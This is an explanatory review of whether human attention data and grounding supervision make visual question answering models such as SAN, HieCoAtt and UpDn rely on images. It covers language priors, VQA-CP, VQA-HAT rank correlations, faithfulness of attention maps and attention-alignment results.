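# Whether human attention data and grounding supervision make visual question answering models look at images

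## Visual question answering and what it means to look at the image

In visual question answering (VQA), a system receives an image and a question about it, such as "What color are the bananas?", and returns a short answer in words, such as "green". *VQA* (2015), by Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, introduced the best-known version of the task, with a dataset of about 205,000 photographs and three questions on each. Crowd workers wrote the questions, with instructions to stump an imaginary smart robot and to ask only questions that require the image to answer. Ten other workers then answered each question. A machine's answer scores min(n/3, 1), where n is the number of workers who gave the same answer, so matching at least three workers earns full marks.

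Most bananas in photographs are yellow, so a model trained on enough questions about the color of bananas can answer "yellow" without using the image and usually be right. Since 2016, researchers have compared where models attend with where people look, partly to find out how often this happens. They soon began training models on image regions that people had marked as relevant, hoping to make the models use the image.

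### Language priors

A language prior is the pattern of which answers usually follow which question wordings, and a model can use it without the image. The 2015 dataset had strong language priors. People who guessed without seeing the image scored 40.81%, compared with 83.30% for people who saw it. Models given only the question scored 48 to 50%, presumably beating the guessing humans because the models had learned the dataset's answer frequencies while the people had only common sense. Adding the image raised the best of these models from 50.39% to 57.75%, a gain of about seven points, compared with more than forty for people.

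In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading further gives 87% accuracy. These patterns arise partly because workers could see the image when they wrote their questions, and people seldom ask about a clock tower unless the image contains one.

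To fix this, they built a second version of the dataset, VQA v2. For each question, workers searched 24 similar photographs for one where the same question had a different answer. The workers gave up on 22% of the questions, typically ones that needed something rare, such as a banana that was not yellow. The 2016 challenge winner, trained on the old data, scored 60.36% on the old validation set and 54.22% on the new one. A question-only model trained on the full new data still scored 43.01%, so the pairing weakened the prior but left much of it in place.

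Current vision-language models, large networks that take in images and text and write free text, handle the banana case much better. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these models on recoloured everyday objects, with questions like "What color is this strawberry?" about a blue strawberry. All three scored above 80%, and their mistakes were mostly between neighbouring hues. Other conflicts between the image and the usual answer remain hard. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that answer "2" when asked how many legs are visible on a three-legged peacock. Adding 16 worked examples to the prompt raised the largest tested model's accuracy by 27.2 percentage points on images that contradict the usual answer. Much of the failure therefore came from the prior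 overriding a visual ability the model already had.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on six widely used benchmarks with the images removed. The models kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy. This figure shows how many benchmark questions a model can get right from text, so it reflects the benchmarks as much as the models. It doesn't show what the same model does with an image when it has one.

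### VQA-CP, a test with changed answer frequencies

An ordinary test set has the same answer frequencies as the training data, so a memorised prior helps a model score well. Researchers call this an in-distribution test. To remove the advantage, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, redivided the existing VQA questions between training and test so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between the two. They named the new split VQA-CP, short for "changing priors", and made one version for each version of the VQA dataset. It is an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, meaning that its answer frequencies deliberately differ from those in the training data.

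The construction starts by grouping questions that share both their opening words and their answer. "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" goes into the same group as "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white", but the dog question with the answer "black" goes into a different group. Each whole group then goes into either the training set or the test set, so no combination of opening words and answer appears in both.

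A greedy procedure assigns each group to the training or test set. It places one group in the test set, then adds to the training set the unassigned group that has the most test-set words still missing from training. This repeats until the test set holds about a third of the data, and the remaining groups go to training. Choosing groups by their words is meant to keep test questions from covering things the model had no chance to learn. In the version built from VQA v2, the training questions contain 99% of the content words in the test questions.

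In the version built from the 2015 data, "white" and "red" are common answers to "What color" questions in the training set, while "black" is the most common in the test set. For "What sport" questions, the most common answer changes from "tennis" to "skiing". The photographs in both sets come from the same source.

Scores fell sharply on the version built from VQA v2. A question-only model dropped from 43.01% under the ordinary split to 15.95%, an early attention model from 52.02% to 24.96%, and the 2016 challenge winner from 59.71% to 36.33%. These drops are good evidence that the models had been relying on the prior. A higher score on the new split is weaker evidence that a model has stopped doing so. Answer frequencies in training and test are roughly inverse, and *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) shows that a model can gain just by avoiding answers that were common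 in training.

### How UpDn computes an answer

Most of the experiments on human-marked regions use the same base model, UpDn, short for "bottom-up top-down". *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) introduced it, and an ensemble of 30 copies won that year's VQA Challenge. *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) gives the full specification. The model chooses from a fixed set of 3,129 answers, those that occur more than eight times in the training data, and works in five steps.

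1. **Objects.** A separately trained object detector draws boxes around things in the photograph, either a fixed 36 or a variable number up to 100. Each box i becomes a feature vector vᵢ, a list of 2,048 numbers that describe the appearance of that region. The detector also produces labels such as "banana", but UpDn uses only the vectors.

2. **Question.** The model cuts the question off after 14 words and turns each word into 300 numbers. A recurrent network, which processes the words in order, condenses them into a single vector q of 512 numbers.

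3. **Attention weights.** For each region the model computes a raw score from the region and the question together, aᵢ = w · f([vᵢ, q]), where w and f are learned. A softmax then converts the raw scores into weights: αᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ). The weights are positive and sum to 1.

4. **Pooling.** The model adds up the region vectors in proportion to their weights, v̂ = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ. One vector now stands for the whole image, and a region with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to it.

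5. **Answer scores.** The model transforms q and v̂ separately and multiplies them number by number, h = g(q) ∘ k(v̂). A final classifier turns h into a score between 0 and 1 for each candidate answer, and the highest score wins.

The "bottom-up" part is the detector, which picks out regions without regard to the question, and the "top-down" part is the weighting of those regions, which depends on the question.

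Training compares UpDn's answer scores with the answers people gave. It doesn't check which regions the model attends to, so the attention weights settle wherever they help the model match those answers. The question helps set these weights in step 3, and step 5 uses it again, separately from the image. If k(v̂) were nearly the same for every photograph, h would depend almost entirely on the question. UpDn would then answer from the language prior, even though its attention weights could still land on sensible objects.

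### Three things "looking" can mean

When somebody says that a model looked at the bananas in an image, they may mean that the bananas had a high attention weight. They may also mean gradient sensitivity, which is how much the score of an answer would change if the features of that region changed slightly. Or they may mean that removing the region from the input changes the answer. A model can have one of these properties without the others.

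In an invented example, a photograph shows green bananas in a wooden crate beside a price sign. A single number, greenness, stands in for the 2,048 features of each region. It is 0.9 for the bananas, 0.1 for the crate and 0.2 for the sign. With attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, respectively, the pooled greenness G is 0.75.

Model A scores "yellow" as 3 − 0.2G and "green" as 1 + 0.2G. The constants 3 and 1 come from the wording of the question, and they favour "yellow" because most bananas in training were yellow. Model B is the same but with 4 in place of 0.2. (UpDn multiplies question and image where this toy example adds them, but the point still holds.) If the bananas are removed, the crate and the sign each get half the attention, and G drops to 0.15.

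| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight on the bananas | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sensitivity of the "green" score to the bananas | 0.16 | 3.2 |
| Answer with all regions present | yellow | green |
| Answer with the bananas removed | yellow | yellow |

Both models attend to exactly the object a person would look at, but Model A still answers from the question alone. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes the same possibility in real networks, where the layers after the attention step may not use its output.

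Gradient sensitivity does somewhat better here. The bananas' sensitivity of 0.16 in Model A is the 0.8 attention weight times the 0.2 in the model's formula, with the weights held fixed. The crate and the sign each have a sensitivity of 0.02. Ranking regions by sensitivity puts the bananas first in both models, so the ranking alone can't distinguish the models. The size of the sensitivity can, but in a real network these values have no fixed scale, so it is hard to say how large is large enough.

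Removing an object from the image comes closest to showing whether the model relies on it, because it tests the effect on the answer itself. The result can still be ambiguous. The answer may stay the same because a second bunch of bananas in the background carries the same information, or change because the edited image is unlike anything in training. Researchers often record the drop in the answer's score as well as whether the answer changes, which catches smaller effects.

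Researchers working on text models argued at length about how far these measures disagree in practice. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. They found that attention often failed to correlate with the gradient measures, and that one could often substitute a completely different set of weights and get the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights inside trained classifiers and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such results do not rule attention out as an explanation in general, and proposed tests for when it can serve as one (summarised in Bastings and Filippova, 2020, *The elephant in the interpretability room*). Most of the models in dispute had a single attention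 step, as UpDn does, so the argument applies fairly directly here.

*Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) ranked the objects in each image by UpDn's attention, by gradient and by the effect of leaving each object out. It then compared the top of each ranking with the objects that annotations list as relevant. On questions where UpDn passed the paper's own test of grounding, the match was 60.9% for attention, 29.8% for leaving objects out and 10.4% for gradient. A claim that UpDn "looks at the right place" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measurement was used.

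### Plausible and faithful explanations

People often present a heat map of attention weights as an explanation of what the model relied on. An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what people consider relevant, and faithful if it accurately describes the model's computation. Model A's attention map is a plausible but unfaithful explanation of its answer "yellow". An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a model answered "green" because crates of that kind usually held unripe fruit in training, a map highlighting the crate would be faithful, but most people would find it odd.

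Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. They also say that a test of faithfulness should involve neither human judgement of the explanation nor human-provided labels. People do not know how the model reached its answer, so their opinion of the explanation can only measure plausibility.

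That rule applies to human attention maps, which record the image areas that people used or looked at. Agreement between a model's heat map and a human one measures plausibility by construction. A plausible map may also be faithful, but researchers have to check that separately, for example by erasing the regions the map ranks highest and seeing whether the model's answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass such checks perfectly and prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs. Six years later, measuring faithfulness is still an open problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as something researchers can assess only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

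Researchers wanted to use the human data to improve visual grounding, which here means basing an answer on the parts of the image that are relevant to the question. (Elsewhere the term often means drawing a box around a named object, which a model can do without using the object to answer anything.) Grounding supervision adds relevance scores for image regions, usually from people, to ordinary VQA training and pushes the model to rely on the regions that score highly. If accuracy then rises, the answers may now depend on the marked regions, or the extra training may have raised accuracy in some other way. In the banana example, the question is whether such training turns Model A into Model B or just makes Model A output "green" more often.

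## 2016: the first comparison of model attention with human attention

Training a model on the image regions that people find relevant requires records of those regions for many questions. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) collected such records for about 60,000 questions from the 2015 VQA dataset and compared them with the attention maps of two leading models.

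Attention was fairly new in VQA in 2016. Papers that proposed attention models often included heat maps that highlighted sensible objects, although the models were trained only to answer correctly. Das and colleagues called it "simply fortuitous" that some of these maps made sense to people, and noted that it was unclear how many did.

### The deblurring task

Eye tracking is expensive at this scale, so the researchers recorded mouse movements instead. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a question and a blurry photograph, and rubbed the mouse over the parts that would help answer the question. Each rub made that spot sharper. The resulting human attention map records how much the worker sharpened each part of the image.

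Earlier researchers had let people move a mouse freely over blurred photographs, which shows what attracts attention in general. Adding a question changes where people look. In one photograph, people sharpened the floor when asked "What type is the surface?" and the area around the player and racket when asked "Which game is being played?"

The team tried three versions of the interface. In the first, workers saw the blurred image and the question, and typed in an answer. They often sharpened large areas lightly while searching, and they couldn't tell when they had seen enough. A worker counting the players in a photograph of three might uncover two, answer "2" and stop, so the map would omit the third. This problem was worst for counting questions and "Is there ..." questions.

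In the second version, workers also saw the correct answer. They were told to sharpen only enough of the image for someone else to answer the question from the result. A worker who knows that the answer is 3 will keep sharpening until the third player is visible.

The third version added the sharp original photograph. Workers had all the information from the start, which should in principle produce the best maps, but they had to imagine a person who couldn't see the photograph. Das and colleagues describe this task as fairly counterintuitive.

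To choose between the three, they showed the partly sharpened images to a second group of people and asked them the questions.

| What the first group saw | Accuracy of the second group |
|---|---|
| Blurred image and question | 75.2% |
| Blurred image, question and answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred image, question, answer and original image | 71.2% |
| *For comparison: second group sees the full image* | 80.0% |

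The second version scored highest of the three, only 1.3 points below the full image. All three had the same kind of blurred background, so the differences between them must come largely from what the workers chose to sharpen. It is harder to tell how much the sharpened regions contribute in total, because the check has no result for the blurred image alone, and a blurry photograph can be enough to recognise a beach or a bus.

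Using the second version, the team collected maps for 58,475 of the 248,349 training questions and 1,374 of the 121,512 validation questions. About 800 workers completed roughly 20,000 paid tasks. The dataset is called VQA-HAT, for "human attention". Each validation question has maps from three different people, so researchers can measure how well people agree with each other. All the comparisons with models use these 1,374 questions, about 1% of the validation set.

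### The two models

Both models divide the image into a grid, unlike the later UpDn, which attends over detected objects. *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2015) describes the first model, the stacked attention network (SAN), which attends twice over a 14 × 14 grid. The first attention layer weights and pools the 196 cells much as UpDn does with objects. The model adds the pooled vector to the question vector and uses the sum as a more specific query for the second layer. For the question "what are sitting in the basket on a bicycle", the first layer spreads its weights over the bicycle, the basket and the dogs in it, and the second concentrates on the dogs.

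*Hierarchical Question-Image Co-Attention for Visual Question Answering* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the other model, HieCoAtt. It produces three attention maps for each image, one based on single words, one on short phrases and one on the whole question. It also weights the words of the question. HieCoAtt led the VQA Challenge when Das and colleagues wrote their paper, with an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 58.9% for SAN.

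### Rank correlation

To compare a model's map with a person's, Das and colleagues shrank both to 14 × 14 cells, ranked the cells in each map from most to least attention, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

Suppose an image has only five regions. People rank them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a model ranks the same regions 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. The ranks differ by 1 for the first four regions and by 0 for the last, so the squared differences d² add up to 4. Spearman's formula, the usual one for rank correlation, gives

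ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8.

Swapping two pairs of neighbours therefore costs 0.2.

The researchers used ranks because the softmax's "temperature" setting can concentrate or spread out a model's attention without changing the order of the cells, and they didn't want that setting to affect the score. But with ranks, every cell counts equally. Most of a photograph is usually irrelevant to a given question, so a large part of the score depends on how the model orders patches of sky and wall.

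Ties make this worse, because all the cells that a worker left blurred have equal values in the human map. Das and colleagues broke the ties by adding tiny random numbers to the human maps, and averaged the results over three trials. No model can predict a random order, so the best achievable score can be well below 1. For example, if a worker sharpened a quarter of the cells (an invented figure) and left the other 147 untouched, a model that ordered the sharpened cells perfectly and ranked them above all the others would score only about 1 − (147/196)³ ≈ 0.58 on average.

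### A saliency model beats the VQA models

The middle column below gives the average correlation over all 1,374 questions. The last column covers only the human maps that do not favour the centre of the image.

| Compared with the human maps | All maps | Without centre-favouring maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.000 | |
| SAN | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| HieCoAtt, word level | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| HieCoAtt, phrase level | 0.256 | 0.048 |
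| HieCoAtt, question level | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | |

On the full set, the VQA models score between 0.25 and 0.26, clearly better than chance but far below the agreement between people. The saliency model scores almost twice as high without receiving the question. Its developers trained it in 2009 to predict where people look when they view an image freely for three seconds. Das and colleagues concluded that current models "do not seem to be 'looking' at the same regions as humans".

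A model can score higher than 0.623, the agreement between people. *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (2017) describes a network trained on VQA-HAT to predict human maps, and it scored 0.045 higher. This is possible because one person's map contains quirks that another person's map doesn't share, while a network can learn what the maps have in common. The same paper presents the 0.623 as a sign that annotators have different views of which area is relevant. That is probably part of the explanation, but random tie-breaking would keep the figure below 1 even if two people sharpened the same cells.

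Das and colleagues also suggested that models agree slightly better with people as they become more accurate. The evidence was thin, because they had only two models, the gap between SAN and the best HieCoAtt map was 0.015, and HieCoAtt's word-level map scored below SAN. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) still repeats the claim as a finding. It doesn't fit well with the results in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025), which reports correlations of about −0.20 with VQA-HAT maps for two far more capable models, though it estimates what they focus on in a different way.

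### Centre bias

People looking at photographs tend to look at the middle, and saliency models learn to predict this. Das and colleagues made an artificial map that favours the centre. Its average correlation was 0.877 with the saliency maps and 0.458 with the human attention maps.

A map of the image centre, identical for every photograph and question, matches human attention much better than any of the VQA models' attention maps do. The saliency model's score of 0.497 is only slightly higher, so most of its agreement with people could come from favouring the centre.

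Das and colleagues suggest that the centre bias in their data comes partly from the VQA questions, whose writers could see the photographs and often asked about a prominent object in the middle. The centre is relevant to such questions, but a model could match the human map there without using the question to decide where to look.

To remove the effect, the researchers dropped every human map that correlated positively with the centre map and repeated the comparison. The order reversed, with HieCoAtt's question-level map coming first at 0.114 and the saliency model falling to −0.063, below all the VQA maps.

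The early version of the paper calls the VQA models' results after this step "promising". In the version for EMNLP, a conference on language processing, Das and colleagues instead write that the result confirms their main finding, that models and people look at different regions. The correlations and the accuracies from the interface check are the same in both versions. Both readings are defensible. HieCoAtt's correlation of 0.114 is very weak, but it is more than nine standard errors above zero, so the model does seem to use the question to find relevant places away from the centre.

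The reversal is less impressive than it looks, because it follows largely from how the researchers chose the human maps. None of the remaining human maps correlates positively with the centre, while the saliency maps correlate with it very strongly, so the two will usually disagree. The VQA models' scores may have dropped partly for the same reason, but the paper doesn't report how strongly the models' maps correlate with the centre, so it is hard to say by how much.

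The paper also doesn't say how many human maps remained. The standard errors rose from 0.004 to around 0.011, which suggests roughly 200 maps if the scores vary about as much as before. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish HieCoAtt's question-level map from the others, but not to rank the others reliably.

### Deblurring compared with looking

A deblurring map differs from a record of where somebody looked. Workers sharpen an image slowly and deliberately, while people move their eyes several times a second, often without noticing. The map can also miss relevant areas, because some things are recognisable through the blur. Someone asked about the colour of a large banana, for example, may need to sharpen little or none of it. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* points out that workers also sometimes sharpen irrelevant areas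 while searching. Researchers have since recorded people's gaze during visual question answering, for example in *VQA-MHUG* (2021).

Showing workers the answer also makes their task different from the model's. The EMNLP version acknowledges that the chosen interface is "a verification task as opposed to actual question answering". The worker looks for evidence that supports a known answer, while the model has to find the answer. A person who had to find it might first check several places that turn out not to matter, and the chosen interface makes those places less likely to be recorded.

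This seems especially problematic when the answer is "no". If the question is "Is there a dog?" and the photograph has no dog, the worker could sharpen the places where a dog might be, or almost nothing, and it isn't obvious which a model should match.

The maps do usually mark helpful regions, since the second group could answer nearly as well from the sharpened images as from the full ones. But they don't provide a standard for where a model should direct its attention while it is still working out its answer.

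### Sufficient and necessary regions

The interface check tests whether the sharpened regions are sufficient for somebody to answer the question. Das and colleagues explain why this is a weak requirement. If a region containing a cat is sufficient to answer "What animal is present in the picture?", then so is any larger region that includes the cat, up to the whole photograph.

The researchers argue that a map of the necessary region, meaning the smallest one that still allows a correct answer, is ill-defined at the level of pixels. People can still recognise the cat when random pixels of it are blacked out, whichever pixels those are, so there is no single smallest set. The researchers leave open what units, perhaps objects or parts of objects, would make the idea meaningful. The instruction to sharpen as little as possible and a payment system that rewards fast work push workers towards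 small regions, but they don't solve the problem.

A photograph often contains several regions that would each be enough to answer the question, which complicates the comparison. The racket, the net or the markings on the court could each show which game people are playing. If the human map shows the racket and the model attends to the net, the correlation may be low even though the model's evidence is just as good. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the model attended to the wrong region. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve this problem if people tend to use one kind of evidence and models another.

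### Similar maps and actual use

A high correlation would also be hard to interpret. Models A and B from the banana example would get the same score against any human map, even though only Model B's answer depends on the bananas.

SAN could in principle behave like Model A, because its classifier receives the question vector as well as the pooled image vectors. Yang and colleagues also examined 100 of its mistakes on COCO-QA, a dataset with questions generated from image captions. In 22 of them the model attended to the wrong region, and in 42 it attended to the right region but still gave a wrong answer. The remaining 36 had ambiguous or incorrect labels. These judgements come from looking at heat maps and cover only errors, but they suggest that finding the right region was often not the main difficulty.

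Lu and colleagues tested HieCoAtt's attention more directly. They retrained the model with its question-level attention replaced by uniform weights, which treat every cell and every word alike. Validation accuracy fell from 57.0% to 55.3%. The same change lowered accuracy by 0.3 points at the phrase level and 0.2 at the word level. A version with no image attention at any level still scored 54.8%.

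A model trained without the attention maps that Das and colleagues compared with people's was only about two points less accurate. The original HieCoAtt may still have relied on its attention, because a model retrained without it can learn other ways to reach the same answers. But the small difference makes it risky to treat the maps as an explanation of how the model reached its answers.

In *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016), from the same laboratory, measured in two ways which parts of an image affected the answers of a VQA model with no attention mechanism. One method covered each cell of a 16 × 16 grid in turn with a grey patch and recorded how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. The other was guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient sensitivity that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. They compared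 the maps from both methods with the same 1,374 human maps, using the same rank correlation.

Guided backpropagation scored 0.292 and the grey patches 0.173. The guided backpropagation score is higher than that of any attention map in the original comparison, although the model was less accurate than HieCoAtt and had no attention weights. This also counts against the idea that better models match human attention more closely. But the researchers didn't repeat the test without the centre-favouring maps, so some of the agreement may again be due to centre bias.

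The gap between 0.292 for the gradient method and 0.173 for covering regions of the image is perhaps more informative, since both figures describe one model answering the same questions. Covering a region comes closer than a gradient does to testing whether the model relies on that region, and here its results agreed less with human attention.

Das and colleagues suggested from the start that their maps could also be used to train models. In the journal version, published in October 2017, they kept the conclusion that models and people look at different regions. They also added a model trained to match the human maps, which answered more accurately. Two years later, Selvaraju and colleagues, who included two members of the VQA-HAT team, used human attention maps to train what a model relies on as well as where it looks.

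## 2017 to 2019: training attention weights to match human maps

The simplest form of grounding supervision penalises a model for attending to regions that people did not mark. Each region i has a cue hᵢ, a relevance score taken from the human map. Once scaled to sum to 1, the cues have the same form as the attention weights αᵢ, and training can minimise

L = L_answer + λ · D(h, α).

L_answer is the usual penalty for wrong answers, D measures the distance between the cues and the weights, and λ sets how much that distance counts. A common choice for D is the cross-entropy, −Σᵢ hᵢ log αᵢ.

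Suppose people marked only the bananas in the earlier example, so the cues for bananas, crate and sign are 1, 0 and 0. With attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the cross-entropy is −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22, and it would fall to zero if the bananas had all the attention. Its derivative with respect to each raw score aᵢ is αᵢ − hᵢ, so a training step raises the bananas' score in proportion to 0.2 and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.1 each.

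### What the loss can change

In UpDn, the distance term can adjust the attention step and the question encoder. Only L_answer trains the layers that turn the pooled image vector into an answer, because the attention weights don't depend on those layers.

For example, if training moves all of Model A's attention to the bananas, the pooled greenness G rises from 0.75 to 0.9. "Yellow" then scores 3 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 2.82 and "green" scores 1.18, so the answer is still wrong.

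Better attention could still help indirectly. L_answer trains the later layers on the attention step's output, and they may learn more easily from a vector with less of the crate and sign mixed in. In the example, the model answers "green" once the number multiplying G exceeds 1/G. Moving all the attention to the bananas lowers that threshold from 1.33 to 1.11. But Model A multiplies G by only 0.2, and if nearly all the bananas in training are yellow, raising that number would reduce L_answer very little.

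### Three early systems

Gan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *VQS*, suspected that deblurring maps were poor training data because they often cover part of an object and some background. They instead used object outlines, which already existed for the photographs in the VQA dataset. Annotators saw a photograph with its outlines, a question and the correct answer, and chose the objects that answered the question. For "What is on the bench next to woman?", the right choice was the purse alone. Crowd workers were inconsistent on questions about activities, so the researchers trained ten students in person. The dataset covers 96,508 questions.

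The team trained an attention network like SAN's to match the chosen outlines, using the cross-entropy loss. They then added its output to a simple network that picks the best of 18 candidate answers, and accuracy rose from 67.4% to 68.9%. The simple network had no attention before, so the comparison can't separate the effect of adding attention from the effect of supervising it.

Gan and colleagues also trained the same system on different maps. It scored 68.42% with VQA-HAT maps, 68.65% with boxes drawn around the chosen objects and 68.94% with the outlines. Precise maps may be slightly better, although the outlines cover more questions than VQA-HAT. When trained with the outlines on a 7 × 7 grid instead of 14 × 14, the system scored only 67.41%, no better than the network without attention.

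Qiao and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, made up for the shortage of human attention maps with predicted ones. They used their network for predicting human attention, trained on VQA-HAT, to produce a map for every question in VQA v2. They then trained a VQA model with a squared-error loss on these maps. Accuracy rose from 61.55% to 61.66% in a version with one attention map per question, and from 61.84% to 61.99% in a version with two. Counting questions gained the most, about 0.4 points. The researchers concluded that attending to the regions people focus on helps, but they report a single score for each version, and differences this small could easily come from chance between training runs.

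The model pools the image features with its own attention maps, but their loss applies to a separate map that an extra recurrent network computes from those maps. The extra network could learn to produce human-like maps while the weights used for pooling barely change.

In *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining*, Zhang, Niebles and Soto (2018) made attention maps from existing annotations instead of collecting relevance judgements. They used Visual Genome, a dataset of about 108,000 photographs with boxes around objects and short descriptions of regions. For each question, their program picked the region whose description shared the most nouns and verbs with the question and answer, requiring at least two matches. It also picked objects whose names matched a noun. This produced maps for about 700,000 of a million questions.

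Their loss uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differs from the cross-entropy only by a constant when the cues are fixed. Because the maps were imperfect, they let the weight of this term fade during training:

λ(t) = 0.5 × (1 + cos(πt / t_max)).

The weight on the attention supervision starts at 1 and reaches 0 at step t_max, so the model is increasingly free to attend to whatever helps it answer. The researchers added this supervision to three existing models and compared the resulting attention with the human attention maps in VQA-HAT.

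| Model | Rank correlation with human maps | Accuracy on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| MCB (2016 challenge winner) | 0.276 | 62.27% |
| MCB, fading supervision | 0.517 | 62.24% |
| MCB, constant supervision | 0.580 | 60.51% |
| MFB | 0.276 | 65.22% |
| MFB, fading supervision | 0.416 | 65.36% |
| MFH | 0.354 | 66.17% |
| MFH, fading supervision | 0.483 | 66.31% |

With fading supervision, the attention became much more human-like, but accuracy hardly changed. With λ fixed at 1, the correlation between MCB's attention and the human maps came close to the 0.623 found between two people, but the model lost almost two points of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to the attention loss dominating the later stages of training.

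Some of the improvement in the match may come simply from learning to attend to the middle of the photograph. In the comparison by Das and colleagues, a fixed map of the image centre scored 0.458, which is within the range of the three models with fading supervision.

All three teams used in-distribution tests, where relying on the language prior raises a model's score, so the small gains don't show whether supervision made the models use the image more.

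### Attention alignment on VQA-CP

Selvaraju and colleagues ran the more demanding test in 2019, as a baseline for HINT, their method of training the answer's sensitivity to image regions. They fine-tuned a trained UpDn model with an added loss on its attention weights, using VQA-HAT maps for about 6% of the questions. Since UpDn attends over objects, they scored each object by comparing the average value of the human map inside its box with the average outside.

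Their loss compares the model's ranking with people's. If people rank the bananas above the crate but the model gives the crate more attention, the loss adds the difference between the two weights. Pairs in the right order add nothing. Model A would get no penalty because its attention already ranks the bananas first.

*Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) lists different scores for what it presents as the same baseline and credits those scores to the HINT paper.

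| | VQA-CP | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn, in Selvaraju and colleagues | 39.49% | 62.85% |
| With attention alignment | 39.37% | 63.24% |
| UpDn, in Wu and Mooney | 39.7% | 63.5% |
| With attention alignment | 38.5% | 61.0% |

Attention alignment gained 0.4 points on VQA v2 in one set of figures and lost 2.5 in the other. It didn't help on VQA-CP in either set.

The overall score was nearly unchanged at 39.37%, but accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 45.21% to 43.02%, while accuracy on questions that were neither yes/no nor counting rose from 42.98% to 45.00%. The rise may not reflect better use of the image, because accuracy in the same category falls by 2.3 points in Wu and Mooney's figures.

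### The occlusion test

Selvaraju and colleagues called the failure of attention alignment surprising. They attributed it to the layers after the attention step, which can ignore that step's output, as in Model A.

To support this, they measured how much each object mattered to UpDn's answer. They masked the features of one object at a time, ran the model again and recorded the change in the score of its original answer. Ranking the objects by this change gives an order of importance that doesn't depend on the attention weights or on human judgement. The rank correlation with this order was only 0.10 for attention, compared with 0.48 for gradient sensitivity.

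Masking can miss an object's importance when something else carries the same information, which can easily happen in UpDn because its boxes often overlap. Many irrelevant objects will also have effects close to zero, and their order is mostly noise. But both problems would also lower the correlation for gradients, so they don't easily explain the gap between 0.10 for attention and 0.48 for gradients. A better objection is that gradients and masking both measure how the answer score responds to a change in the input, so they are likely to agree with each other more than with attention. Even so, 0.10 is very low for a quantity that people present as showing what the model relied on.

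The test shows that attention was a poor guide to importance in UpDn, which supports the diagnosis but does not quite establish it. A direct check would compare the effect of masking the marked objects before and after attention alignment. If the attention weights changed but the effect of masking did not, the later layers would indeed be ignoring the change.

There are at least two other possible reasons for the failure. UpDn's attention may have needed little correction. Before any human supervision, the box with the most attention already overlapped substantially with areas people had marked in another dataset (the shared area was 0.57 of the combined area). The detector may also have missed or misidentified the relevant objects. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) later found that attention alignment does help when the input contains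 the information needed to answer. So the later layers sometimes use better attention, even though they don't have to.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In the dispute among text researchers, Jain and Wallace based their case partly on replacing a model's attention weights with different ones. *Attention is not Explanation* gives the example of a negative film review in which the word "waste" has a high attention weight. Changing the weights to emphasise "was" instead left the prediction at 0.01, which is strongly negative. A heat map of the original weights would suggest that "waste" was responsible for the prediction, but the model gives the same output when it attends mostly to "was".

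Their correlations with gradients were also modest. On film reviews, the average was about 0.37 for a recurrent network, which mixes information between words, and about 0.65 for a simpler network that processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace suggest that mixing lowers the correlation, because the weight on "waste" applies to a vector that also carries information about the words around it.

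UpDn has no recurrent network mixing its objects, so on this account its attention should be fairly trustworthy, but its correlation with masking was 0.10. One possible reason is that an attention weight measures how much of an object's vector enters the pool, regardless of what the vector contains. A heavily weighted object can have little effect if its features don't make one answer more likely than another.

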